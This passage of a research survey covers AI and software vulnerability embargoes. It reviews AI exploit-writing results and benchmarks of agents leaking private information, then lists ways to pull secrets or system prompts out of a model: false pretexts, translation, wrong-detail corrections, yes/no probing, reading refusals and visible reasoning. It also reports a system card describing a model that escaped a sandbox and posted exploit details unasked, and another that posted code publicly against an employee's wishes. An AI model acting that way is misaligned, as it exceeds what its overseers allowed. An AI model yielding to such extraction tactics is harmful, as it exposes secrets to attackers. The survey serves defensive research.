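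Triggering a flaw usually just crashes the program, and an attacker who wants control must do more. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured both stages in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026). They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 fixes to the Windows kernel. For Windows, the model also had Microsoft's advisories but no source code.

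| Software | Fixes tested | Flaws triggered | Full exploits | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 14 | 8 | first exploit in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 8 | about $2,000 per exploit |

The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. But the median Firefox fix in the test was public for 19 days before users received it. If a model needed an hour to write an exploit, an attacker would have had most of that time left to use it.

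### Are real attackers this fast?

*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's security company Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), reports that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Madhavapeddy cites this figure to support his argument.

But a negative number reflects attacks on flaws that the attackers had found or obtained in another way, since they can't have learned from a patch that didn't exist yet. A few early attacks can also pull down the mean. If attackers exploit six flaws five days after their patches and a seventh 79 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days, although six of the seven attacks came after the patch. Kutscher adds that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

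In *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found no sign in public records up to mid-2026 that exploitation had sped up. They used the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Among flaws listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay from publication to listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. They also note that Mandiant's mean time to exploitation had already dropped from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

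Attacks can come much faster in individual cases. Madhavapeddy cites Marimo, a Python programming tool, which someone first tried to attack nine hours after the advisory, when no public exploit was available. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the trend is flat because defenders may have kept pace with a larger number of flaws, or because attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the lists record. The records start at publication, so they can't be used to measure how much a hint helps someone during an embargo.

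### What rediscovery still costs

A hint isn't always enough to find a flaw. GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the web flaws even when it knew the page and the type. Pu and colleagues' agent had the fixes and still failed on 44 of 100 flaws in its first run. Repeated runs raised its successes from 56 to 64, where they levelled off, so an attacker can't always make up for a weak search by running more searches. The agent did worst with race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, triggering 29% of them compared with 64% of the others.

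An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. If the library is obscure, nobody may want to spend a few thousand dollars and some expert time on it. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that the chance of someone else finding a privately held flaw is about 5.7% a year, or roughly 1.4% over a 90-day embargo. If that rate still held, most embargoed flaws would stay secret as long as nobody hinted at them.

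In important software, it is probably no longer rare for someone else to find the same flaw during an embargo. The PHP and Linux flaws each had more than one finder before their embargoes ended. These cases drew attention because they were unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how often this now happens. But a cost of $2,000 won't deter someone who wants access to a large share of the world's web servers.

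Skill is becoming less of a barrier too. In the Windows test, only the restricted Mythos Preview produced full exploits. But four months after Anthropic's partners got access to it, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. Lbath and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Most of the published tests of hints and patches also use models that newer ones have since surpassed.

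The effort needed to find a vulnerability is therefore a reason to keep protecting details after a rumour has spread. If people know that a fix is coming, the component is still worth hiding. If they also know the component, it is still worth hiding the type of flaw and its exact trigger, especially when the flaw depends on timing. A reliable exploit is worth withholding even after the fix is public, because many attackers who can crash a program can't take control of it.

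### A graded list of hints

The list below uses the parsing library as an example and runs from the least revealing disclosure to the most. The order is partly a matter of judgement, but the middle levels resemble those in *CyberGym* (2025). That test gives AI agents first the code alone, then a description of the flaw, then a record of the crash, and finally the fix.

A hint's grade also depends on what is already public. Spengler named only a type of flaw, which is grade 4. But he was talking about a public fix, which is a grade 7 disclosure, so he showed people which fix to study.

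| Grade | What gets out | What a searcher still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release is coming on the 14th | Guess whether it contains a security fix; an unusual date makes that easier |
| 2 | The release fixes a security flaw | Search the whole library, knowing that there is something to find |
| 3 | The flaw is critical, and an attacker can use it remotely | Search the code that handles outside input, knowing that the result is valuable |
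| 4 | The component or the type: "the file reader" or "a missing length check" | Search one component for any flaw, or the whole library for one kind |
| 5 | The component and the type together | Check a small amount of code for one mistake |
| 6 | The function's name or a record of the crash | Work out what input causes the failure |
| 7 | The fix, with or without an explanation | Work backwards from the changed lines to a way of triggering the flaw |
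| 8 | A file that crashes the library | Turn the crash into control of the computer |
| 9 | The full exploit | Choose a target and deliver the file |

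## Do AI models judge correctly who may be told what?

An assistant can leak any grade of information on that list without being attacked. In the parsing library example, it would do so just by correctly explaining a user's reported crash in a public comment. Researchers have tested AI models for this kind of misjudgement since 2023, mostly with personal secrets such as illnesses and job searches, and models still make it often.

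### Who, what and on what condition

Most of these tests are based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under the theory, sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A doctor can properly receive a patient's medical history but violates those norms by passing it to an insurance company for marketing. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues explain in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) that people who call something secret usually mean it is secret from certain people, not from everyone.

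Nissenbaum describes each flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, such as a promise of confidentiality. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper.

Suppose the assistant writes, "The file reader doesn't check the length field." The sender is the assistant, the subject is the library, and the type of information is the cause of a flaw. Those three stay the same in every row below, so whether the flow is proper depends on the recipient and the condition.

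| Recipient | Condition | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| A distributor's engineer on linux-distros | Day 1, on the private list, to prepare an update | Yes |
| The engineer's colleague in sales | Day 1, out of interest | No, because the colleague isn't working on the fix |
| The same engineer, asking in a public issue | Day 5 | No, because anyone can read the reply |
| A search company | Day 5, as a search query | No, because the company has no part in the fix |
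| Any user, in a public issue | Day 14, after the release | Yes |

Once the embargo ends, withholding the explanation is a mistake, because users need it to decide how urgently to update. An assistant therefore has to know whether the release has happened, rather than rely on a fixed list of forbidden topics. It can't infer this from the planned date, because release dates can change. The PHP team, for example, moved its release forward by a day.

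A person's job can also mislead an assistant. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) distinguishes people who have no claim to the information from people whose role entitles them to it in another setting but not in the present conversation. An assistant should withhold it from both. The engineer in the table belongs to the second group, because he or she is entitled to know about the flaw only on the private list.

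### Knowing the rule and acting on it

Mireshghallah and colleagues built ConfAIde, one of the first tests based on the theory. It has four levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, a model only rates how sensitive a type of information is. At the highest, it reads the transcript of a meeting in which people discuss a secret about a colleague who joins later, then writes a summary for everyone. The summary has to leave out the secret but include a public fact, such as a deadline.

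The correlation between OpenAI's GPT-4's and people's ratings of sensitivity was 0.8 at the lowest level of the test, but only 0.1 at the third. At the highest level, GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, despite instructions to protect privacy. That level had only 20 transcripts, and both models are now very old.

A year later, in *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers about privacy norms with their actions. They collected 493 examples of improper sharing, each described by the five parameters, and expanded each into a short story and a record of an agent's work that stops before the last step. They asked models whether the sharing was acceptable, then had them complete the task. In one example, an agent helping John write to his manager finds in his calendar that he is talking to other companies about a new job.

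GPT-4 did well on the questions. But when the models wrote the messages, GPT-4 leaked private information in 25.7% of cases and Meta's Llama-3-70B did so in 38.7%, even when told to protect privacy.

The way the models were questioned also helps explain the gap. The correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly without understanding any norm. Each question also pointed to the sensitive item, whereas a model writing an email has to identify that item unprompted while producing a useful email. An assistant in a private tracker has the same difficulty. If a coordinator asks whether it may discuss private reports in public, a correct "no" is weak evidence that the assistant will keep them out of its next comment.

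*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) likewise found that testing agents on complete tasks was more realistic than asking them questions about privacy. It tested web agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents were supposed to use sensitive information only when a task required it, but they often used it when the task didn't.

### Tests of agents in 2026

Newer tests give an agent a simulated workspace of emails, documents and calendars. The researchers decide in advance which items the agent's message must include and which it must leave out. Then, without attacking the agent, they ask it to do an ordinary task, such as writing a status update for a manager, and check whether the message meets both requirements.

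*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, used 125 workplace tasks, each normally with four items to share and four to withhold. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested agents that work across a user's personal apps. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

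| Test | Tasks | Systems | Tasks with a leak, lowest to highest | How the researchers chose tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 125 | 9 models | 15.8% to 50.9% | Wrote some and generated the rest to resemble real business |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 | 15 agents | 13.7% to 98.3% | Searched for tasks that made other models leak |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 | 12 agents | 32.5% to 94.4% | Kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked |

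The rates are so high largely because two of the three studies deliberately collected tasks on which models fail, as the last column shows. Their percentages therefore don't show how often an agent leaks in ordinary work. They are better for comparing agents, and the differences are large. In Guo and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99.0% of the tasks and leaked on 94.4%. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, completed 97.1% and leaked on 32.5%. The same model leaked on 43.6% when it ran in different software, OpenClaw.

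Some agents have low leak rates because they do less. DeepSeek-R1 had the 15.8% leak rate in Fu and colleagues' test, but it passed on only about half of the information the recipients needed. In Goel and Gurevych's test, GPT-5.4 leaked on 18.8% of all tasks but refused 41.9% of them, and it leaked on 32.4% of the tasks it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest leak rate, 13.7%, and refused only 1.7% of tasks. But when it had to operate the apps on screen, it leaked in six of the 14 runs it completed, a small sample.

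Guo and colleagues also ran every task five times, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46.0% of the tasks. If every task had carried the same independent 32.5% chance of a leak on each run, that share would have been about 86% (1 − 0.675^5). The leaks are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, on which the assistant leaks repeatedly. A coordinator who tests an assistant beforehand on a realistic set of tasks could find many of the tasks on which it leaks, but one run without a leak doesn't prove that a task is safe.

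### Why helpful agents say too much

GPT-5 leaked more often when Fu and colleagues asked it to be thorough and concrete. When the user also listed things to include, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled. Part of that increase comes from the agent following instructions, since in one example the user tells it to mention that the user has been considering delaying the recipient's promotion.

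Guo and colleagues report a clearer misjudgement. A recruiting coordinator asked GPT-6 Astra for a complete and precise update on job candidates, in the wording of the source documents. The agent copied a note about one applicant's criminal record into an email to the hiring manager, who was entitled to know about qualifications and interview stages but not the criminal record. A maintainer who tells an assistant to "give a full explanation of the crash" creates the same pressure to disclose too much.

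A crowded context also makes this judgment harder. When Fu and colleagues increased the items in each task from one to 12 of each kind, GPT-5 leaked on more tasks and left out more of what the recipient needed. Longer documents also led to more leaks. A tracker full of private reports, each with comments and attachments, has both many items and long documents.

Choosing a larger model may not help. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models passed on more of the necessary information but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models leak less because they miss sensitive details in long documents, while large ones put the user's request ahead of unstated norms. More reasoning before the answer reduced GPT-5's leaks only slightly.

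Agents are better at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average, Guo and colleagues' agents leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and US social security numbers 29.4%, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. If the same pattern holds for embargoes, an assistant would probably protect the exploit file but give away the release date or the component's name, which look like ordinary project news. Either detail could reveal that a flaw exists, and learning that accounted for most of the attacker's savings in the invented prices for searching the library.

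*Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, found that seeing others reveal private information made agents more likely to treat such information as shareable. During the PHP leak, a human security team publicly confirmed a rumour that was already circulating. An assistant that reads a public thread of guesses about an embargoed flaw could make the same mistake by telling a user that their guess is right.

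### Prompts for discretion, and what they cost

A few sentences of instruction can make AI agents leak much less. Goel and Gurevych tested three prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first told the agent to read only what the task required. The second gave it four points to check, including whether each item was necessary and appropriate for the recipient. The third required it to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing. With the third prompt, the leak rate among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages containing everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

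Fu and colleagues got a less encouraging result with GPT-5. With a general instruction to withhold sensitive information, GPT-5 leaked in 21.3% of tasks, down from 27.8%, but it also passed on less of the necessary information, 81.0% instead of 93.0%. When asked to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item, it leaked in 22.1% of tasks and passed on 84.9% of the necessary information. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't contradict each other. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-5.4 had been refusing many of Goel and Gurevych's tasks, and a clear rule may have helped it answer them safely.

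In both studies, the better prompts made the agent think about who would receive the message. This is easy for a public issue, which anyone can read, including attackers. But even with the best of these prompts, the agent leaked information in roughly one in six of the tasks it attempted, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult tasks.

Rules about which requests to refuse may not cover secrets that an assistant volunteers. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test of business agents, includes guidelines for agents to decline requests for another customer's details, internal operational data or confidential company knowledge. The user who reports a crash in the parsing library asks for none of these, so such a rule might never apply when the assistant volunteers the secret.

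Goel and Gurevych also tested a separate model that removed sensitive content from each finished message. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of all tasks, but the share of messages containing everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter wasn't told what the task was, so it also removed necessary information. A filter for public comments would need information about the private reports to recognise a hint, which would give another system access to the secret.

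### Training the judgement

Developers can also train a model to be discreet. *Loyal Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Lan and colleagues trained a model on a small set of artificial examples using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Improper disclosure fell substantially, and the model remained about as good at its tasks.

According to *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the weakness of that experiment is that it based the reward on checking answers for particular strings of text. A model can avoid a forbidden phrase and still reveal its meaning. In the parsing library example, "don't open files from strangers for another week" repeats nothing from the private report, but it reveals that a fix is coming and roughly what kind of flaw it addresses.

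Tamber and colleagues based their training on human judgement instead. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared pairs of agents' answers, marked leaks and missing information, and explained their choices. During training, a judging model read the annotations for a task before scoring new answers to it. Small open models trained this way matched people's views more closely and scored better on existing privacy tests.

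However, people don't always agree on what a leak is. Two annotators gave the same verdict on a response 78.4% of the time. Embargo rules are written down, which should make agreement easier, but experts in the oss-security dispute disagreed about whether a publicly fixed flaw is still secret. Training an assistant for embargo work would mean choosing one project's answer, which other projects might not share.

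### Publishing without being asked

In the cases so far, agents leaked secrets in messages they were asked to write. An agent with internet access can also reveal a secret while doing something else. A web search is the least visible way this can happen, since few people think of a search as a message to anyone.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required both private company documents and the web. Another model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to infer the documents' contents. Individual queries often looked harmless, but an agent that searched for a supermarket's growth in online traffic, and then for something else involving the figure 15%, revealed that the traffic had grown by 15%.

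The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. A warning in the prompt lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less. Training that rewarded only good research made the problem worse, as the table shows.

| Version of the agent | Question chains fully solved | Tasks that leaked a private fact |
|---|---|---|
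| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for good research only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for good research and private queries | 58.1% | 6.5% |

The observer saw every query in order, which is the worst case, since an observer who saw only some of them would learn less. When Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the observer and judge on a sample of 100 tasks, it found more leaks in all three versions but ranked the versions in the same order. Training with the privacy penalty kept almost all the gain in usefulness, so searching discreetly doesn't have to make a model much less useful.

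Searching without leaking the secret may be harder when the secret is a vulnerability. The privacy-trained agent named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%, and still found what it needed. An assistant working on the parsing library could also leave out the library's name, but the name of the faulty function may still identify it. Gurung and colleagues count a correct guess at what the agent is researching as the mildest form of leak, but under an embargo that guess could reveal the whole secret.

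An agent can also post something publicly on its own initiative. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one such case. An earlier version of the model was being tested in a sandbox, a computer closed off from most of the internet, and a simulated user told it to escape and message the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find public websites without being asked. Anthropic interprets the posts as an effort by the model to demonstrate its success.

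In a separate case, an earlier version of the same model was preparing some code for an Anthropic employee and posted it on a public GitHub page, against the employee's wishes. This case is closer to embargo work than the sandbox posts are, because it happened during an ordinary task, while the sandbox posts came from a test that had told the model to break out. Anthropic says all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, which lacked some of the most effective training added later, and that it hasn't seen the final model behave as badly.

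Both incidents show that an agent can publish technical material without being asked, but not how often this happens. Anthropic's automated tests had given the company no clear warning, because they could not easily simulate long sessions on networked computers like those a coordinator's assistant would work in.

Coding agents can also reveal an embargoed fix through the commit message, the short explanation they usually write to accompany a code change. For most changes, it is good practice to state what was wrong and why the new code is right. But if the fix is embargoed and the repository is public, a message like "add missing length check to prevent memory corruption" reveals both the component and the type of flaw. Pu and colleagues' agent could work back from Linux fixes to the flaws more easily when the explanations mentioned a problem.

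Good programming practice also calls for a test that would have caught the mistake. In the parsing library, that test would probably include a file that crashes the old version, which is grade 8 on the list of hints. An agent that follows normal standards could so publish almost everything an attacker needs. Goel and Gurevych's study doesn't cover coding agents, and none of the other tests described here measures this behaviour.

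### From personal secrets to vulnerabilities

No test described here uses an embargoed vulnerability report. Fu and colleagues come closest, because one of their nine categories of workplace secrets includes vulnerability assessments and security incident reports. But that category also covers source code, passwords and system settings, and they report no separate result for vulnerabilities. Guo and colleagues' 39 types of protected information include passwords and access keys but no software flaws.

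Some differences suggest that an assistant would do better with embargoes than with personal secrets. A private report can carry a notice at the top that gives the embargo's end date and forbids sharing, as Stanley's does, whereas Guo and colleagues didn't give their agents the privacy rules, so the agents had to infer what was improper. Agents also tend to leak less to outsiders, and a public comment is open to any outsider. GPT-5 leaked on 16.7% of Fu and colleagues' tasks with an external recipient, compared with 27.8% overall.

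Most of these tests check whether the agent's message contains a particular private item, such as a diagnosis or a salary, but an assistant can break an embargo by revealing much less. An assistant that says "we can't discuss that component until the 14th" reveals no text from the report and might pass such a test, yet it gives away the component and the date. Even a refusal can be a leak if the assistant refuses only when a question is about a real flaw.

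The tests also don't cover secrets after they expire. ConfAIde includes a surprise birthday party, which anyone may discuss afterward, but the task covers only the time before the party. A useful embargo test would put the same question to an assistant before and after the fix is released, and also after a release whose date had changed. It would count withholding the answer in that last case as a failure, because by then attackers can read the fix and users still need an explanation.

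## Can someone get a secret out of an assistant by asking for it?

Unlike the tests of judgement, extraction involves someone trying to obtain the secret. In the parsing library example, that person is a stranger in the public issue tracker.

Whether someone can get a secret out of an assistant by asking depends heavily on the model. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that 296 of 363 models revealed a secret code they had been given to guard, but the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI did not. However, someone looking for an embargoed flaw needs something much less exact than a code, and a model that refuses every direct request can still confirm a guess.

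### Why an instruction isn't a lock

On an ordinary server, a program checks who is asking before it opens a private file. If the check fails, the file stays closed, however the request is worded. A model has no such step. Its context contains the secret, the instruction to protect it and the stranger's question, and all three influence the reply. The instruction makes a leak less likely but can't rule one out.

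A model's operator places instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of the context. Developers train models to give these instructions more weight than a user's messages. This is a learned tendency, and it can fail when a request looks unlike those in training.

Telling an assistant to keep something secret may add little protection. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models system prompts, tried to extract them, and scored how close in meaning the extracted text was to the original, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt. A long description of known extraction tactics, with advice on handling them, lowered it to 0.59. These scores measure similarity, so 0.59 doesn't mean 59% of the text leaked.

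### Ways of asking

A stranger can disguise a request for a secret. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave 12 open models invented records of three people and told them to reveal each person's data only to that person. The table combines results from that study and from Serpa and colleagues. Apertus is an open Swiss model, and Qwen3 is an open Chinese one.

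| Approach | What the stranger does | Result in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Claims to work for a distributor | Qwen3 8B revealed data in 91% of cases where a user falsely claimed to be someone's authorised representative |
| Rewording | Asks for the confidential text in simpler English | 67 models gave up the code |
| Translation | Asks for it in French | 116 models gave up the code |
| Correction | States a wrong detail and asks for the right one | Apertus 8B leaked in 96% of cases, compared with 26% for direct requests |
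| Small questions | Asks for one yes or no at a time | Apertus 8B answered 93% of questions about a person's diagnosis correctly |

The counts for rewording and translation don't show which works better, because Serpa and colleagues tried translation first, then rewording only on the remaining models. The other rates vary widely between models. Google's Gemma 4 almost never fell for the correction request, and with reasoning switched on it gave data to at most 3% of the false representatives. But the larger Gemma model correctly revealed whether another person was older than the user in 96% of cases. A filter that looks for names or numbers from the record wouldn't catch a one-word answer like that.

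### From early tests to current models

Researchers showed early on that hidden prompts were easy to extract. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) reports recovering between 68% and 95% of prompts, at least approximately, from the open models Alpaca and Vicuna. A year later, teams in a contest at the SaTML security conference built defences around a model that held a secret. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers got past every defence at least once, and releases more than 137,000 attack conversations.

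By 2025, leading models could withhold a secret almost every time someone simply asked for it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 scenarios in which they should reveal a secret only to a user with the right password. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld it every time when users simply asked without the password. When the researchers added a standard text designed to override the model's rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld it in only 40% of cases.

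With the same text added, GPT-4o still withheld the secret every time from people who weren't entitled to it, but it answered only 38% of users who gave the correct password, down from 83%. An assistant that treats every unusual message as an attack could likewise refuse a distributor's engineer who has a legitimate question.

Long conversations make the judgement harder. In a second test by Sam and colleagues, users had to give between two and ten passwords, one per message, and the model had to detect if one was wrong. Accuracy generally fell as the conversation grew, although Gemini 2.5 Flash remained reliable. When Zheng and colleagues tried to extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models, 33 revealed theirs after a single request, and the other eight did so over several turns. The researchers didn't know most of the true prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful when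 repeated attempts agreed.

The 2026 test by Serpa and colleagues covered many more models than earlier secret-keeping contests. The researchers gave each model the same random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code or to confirm or deny a guess. An AI agent, partly directed by a researcher, then questioned the models. Seventeen couldn't be tested, and the agent got the code from 296 of the other 346, or 86%. A model was counted if it leaked the code once, and the researchers didn't measure how often each model would leak it again.

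### Confirming a guess

A stranger can find the flaw in the parsing library without seeing any of the report's text. Suppose the library has 200 source files, as in the earlier example with invented prices, and the assistant truthfully answers yes-or-no questions about where the flaw is. Each answer can halve the number of possible files, so eight answers are enough to identify one file among as many as 256. In that example, knowing the file removed almost all of the search cost.

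A refusal can also reveal the secret. If the assistant says that the other parts of the library are fine but declines to discuss the file reader, it has in effect confirmed that the file reader has a flaw.

Otroshi Shahreza observed this pattern in Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, the model refused 75% of the time if the person had one and 25% of the time if they didn't. The model checked the record in its reasoning before it refused, so whether it refused depended on the secret.

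Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a refusal should change the probability that a guess is right. If the assistant is three times as likely to refuse when the guess is right as when it is wrong, a refusal multiplies the odds by three. If a stranger thinks there is a 10% chance that the flaw is in the file reader, the odds are 1 to 9. After one such refusal they are 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

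Serpa and colleagues found a similar leak when they asked three models to repeat a list of random three-character strings. When the list contained nothing from the secret code, each model repeated it in all 20 trials. When the list included a fragment of the code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused in 10 of 20 trials and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused in eight, sometimes explaining that an item overlapped with confidential information. Gemini 3.8 Flash still repeated the list every time. The researchers tested only one fragment, so the exact rates mean little, but the results show that a refusal can confirm a guess.

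A refusal reveals nothing only if the assistant is equally likely to refuse whether the asker's guess is right or wrong. The assistant would therefore have to decline every question about undisclosed flaws in the same way, even when the private tracker is empty. If it answered such questions last month and stopped today, a regular visitor could infer that a report had arrived. A consistent policy would also leave honest users without the assistant's help when they want to know whether a crash is a security problem.

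### Clues in harmless answers

A model can also leak a secret while answering an unrelated request. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers of the same length.

Models tend to avoid the number they are protecting, which leaves a pattern in their other answers. The researchers chose secrets for each model to keep, collected its answers, and trained a small second model to recognise the pattern. It recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. Stricter secrecy instructions made Opus leak more. The second model did no better than chance when Opus had a terse instruction, but got 64% of digits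 right when the instruction was long and emphatic.

This method suits short numbers whose length the attacker knows, and open-ended requests revealed almost nothing, so most of a vulnerability report is a poor target. The release date is a better one because it is short, has few possible values, and the assistant has instructions to protect it, though Fairoze and colleagues didn't test dates.

An assistant can reveal a secret word through longer writing even if it never uses the word. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked for a story that didn't mention or hint at it. No story contained the word, but a second model given the word and two stories could pick the right story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models wrote about conspicuously different things, which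 was also detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, and formal essays leaked the word for only one of the five models tested on them. A brief reply to a bug report leaves less room for such leaks than a long, free-form blog post.

### Secrets in the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some products show this text to users, and others store it in logs. It often contains the secret even when the answer doesn't.

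In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told eight reasoning models to replace private details with placeholders in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of cases, and the other seven did so in about 1% or fewer. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the written reasoning contained private data.

When the researchers made three models reason for six times as long, the share of answers that protected private data rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning that contained private data rose by about 12 points. Some models also mistakenly continued their reasoning in the answer, where the user could read it.

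Later tests found the same problem. In Otroshi Shahreza's study, the protected data appeared only in the reasoning in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference. Sam and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of its reasoning often contained the password. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between models, found that reasoning can also increase what reaches the other party. The reasoning versions of Qwen models had higher leak rates than the ordinary ones, though reasoning alone didn't explain the differences.

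In the parsing library example, the assistant may decline to discuss a crash after writing in its reasoning that the cause is the unchecked length field. If the project publishes the assistant's full working log for transparency, anyone who reads the log can learn the cause despite the refusal. Unlike the other leaks in this section, this one has a simple remedy, which is to treat the reasoning as part of the confidential report.

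### A hundred attempts

The formula for a secret with many holders also applies to repeated attempts on one assistant. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts, about 63% for 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and over 99% for 500.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure can be much lower. If the 1% average comes from one assistant in 100 that always gives in and 99 that never do, the chance of getting the secret is still 1% after asking the same assistant 100 times. Zheng and colleagues found that repeating a plain request to Claude Sonnet 4 didn't help. The best similarity score was 0.80 whether they made three, five or ten attempts.

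Attackers who learn from their failures can do better. When Zheng and colleagues' agent chose new tactics based on earlier replies, its best score rose from 0.76 after three attempts to 0.89 after ten. Attackers can also practise by putting an invented vulnerability report into their own copy of the same commercial model and trying thousands of questions. The project would then see only the question that worked, so blocking users after a few suspicious messages might not help.

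Some models resisted strongly in the last stage of Serpa and colleagues' test. The agent held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that hadn't yet revealed the code, and obtained one more code. That is about 54 conversations for each of the 50 models that held out to the end, if spread evenly. If the conversations had been independent, each with a 1% chance of success, then by the formula about 21 of 50 models would have revealed the code.

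That is good evidence about the models as a group but weak evidence about any one of them. A model with a 1% chance of leaking per conversation would still have a 58% chance of leaking nothing in 54 conversations. A coordinator who needs to rule out a 1% leak rate would have to run several hundred varied attempts on the chosen assistant.

### Newer models and private assistants

The strongest counterargument is that it is much harder to get a secret out of the best current models by asking. Serpa and colleagues found a clear improvement in models from four companies.

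| Company | Recent models that gave up the code | Later models that held out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 |

Newer models have not always done better. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 revealed it. So did every DeepSeek model and every Z.ai text model in the test, including GLM 5.3. This matters to a project that wants to keep embargoed reports away from an inference provider, because it would have to run a downloadable model on its own machines. Many of those models reveal secrets more easily under questioning than the best commercial models do.

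Serpa and colleagues also tested an easier kind of secrecy than an embargo requires, because they counted a leak only if the whole code appeared. An embargo needs a broader definition of a leak, like the one in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which includes text with the same meaning as the secret, even if an attacker pieces it together over several conversations.

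Restricting access is a more dependable defence than relying on a model to refuse. Everyone who succeeded in these tests could send messages to a model that held the secret. If the coordinator's assistant takes questions only from people working on the fix, a stranger can't question it. A separate assistant without access to the private tracker could answer public issues, though it couldn't spot new reports of flaws already under embargo.

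The assistant in the parsing library example has no such restriction, because anyone who opens a public issue can start a conversation with it. The project could stop it from replying to strangers, but the assistant would still have to read what they write to watch for duplicates of the embargoed flaw.

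## Can hidden instructions make an assistant leak embargoed information?

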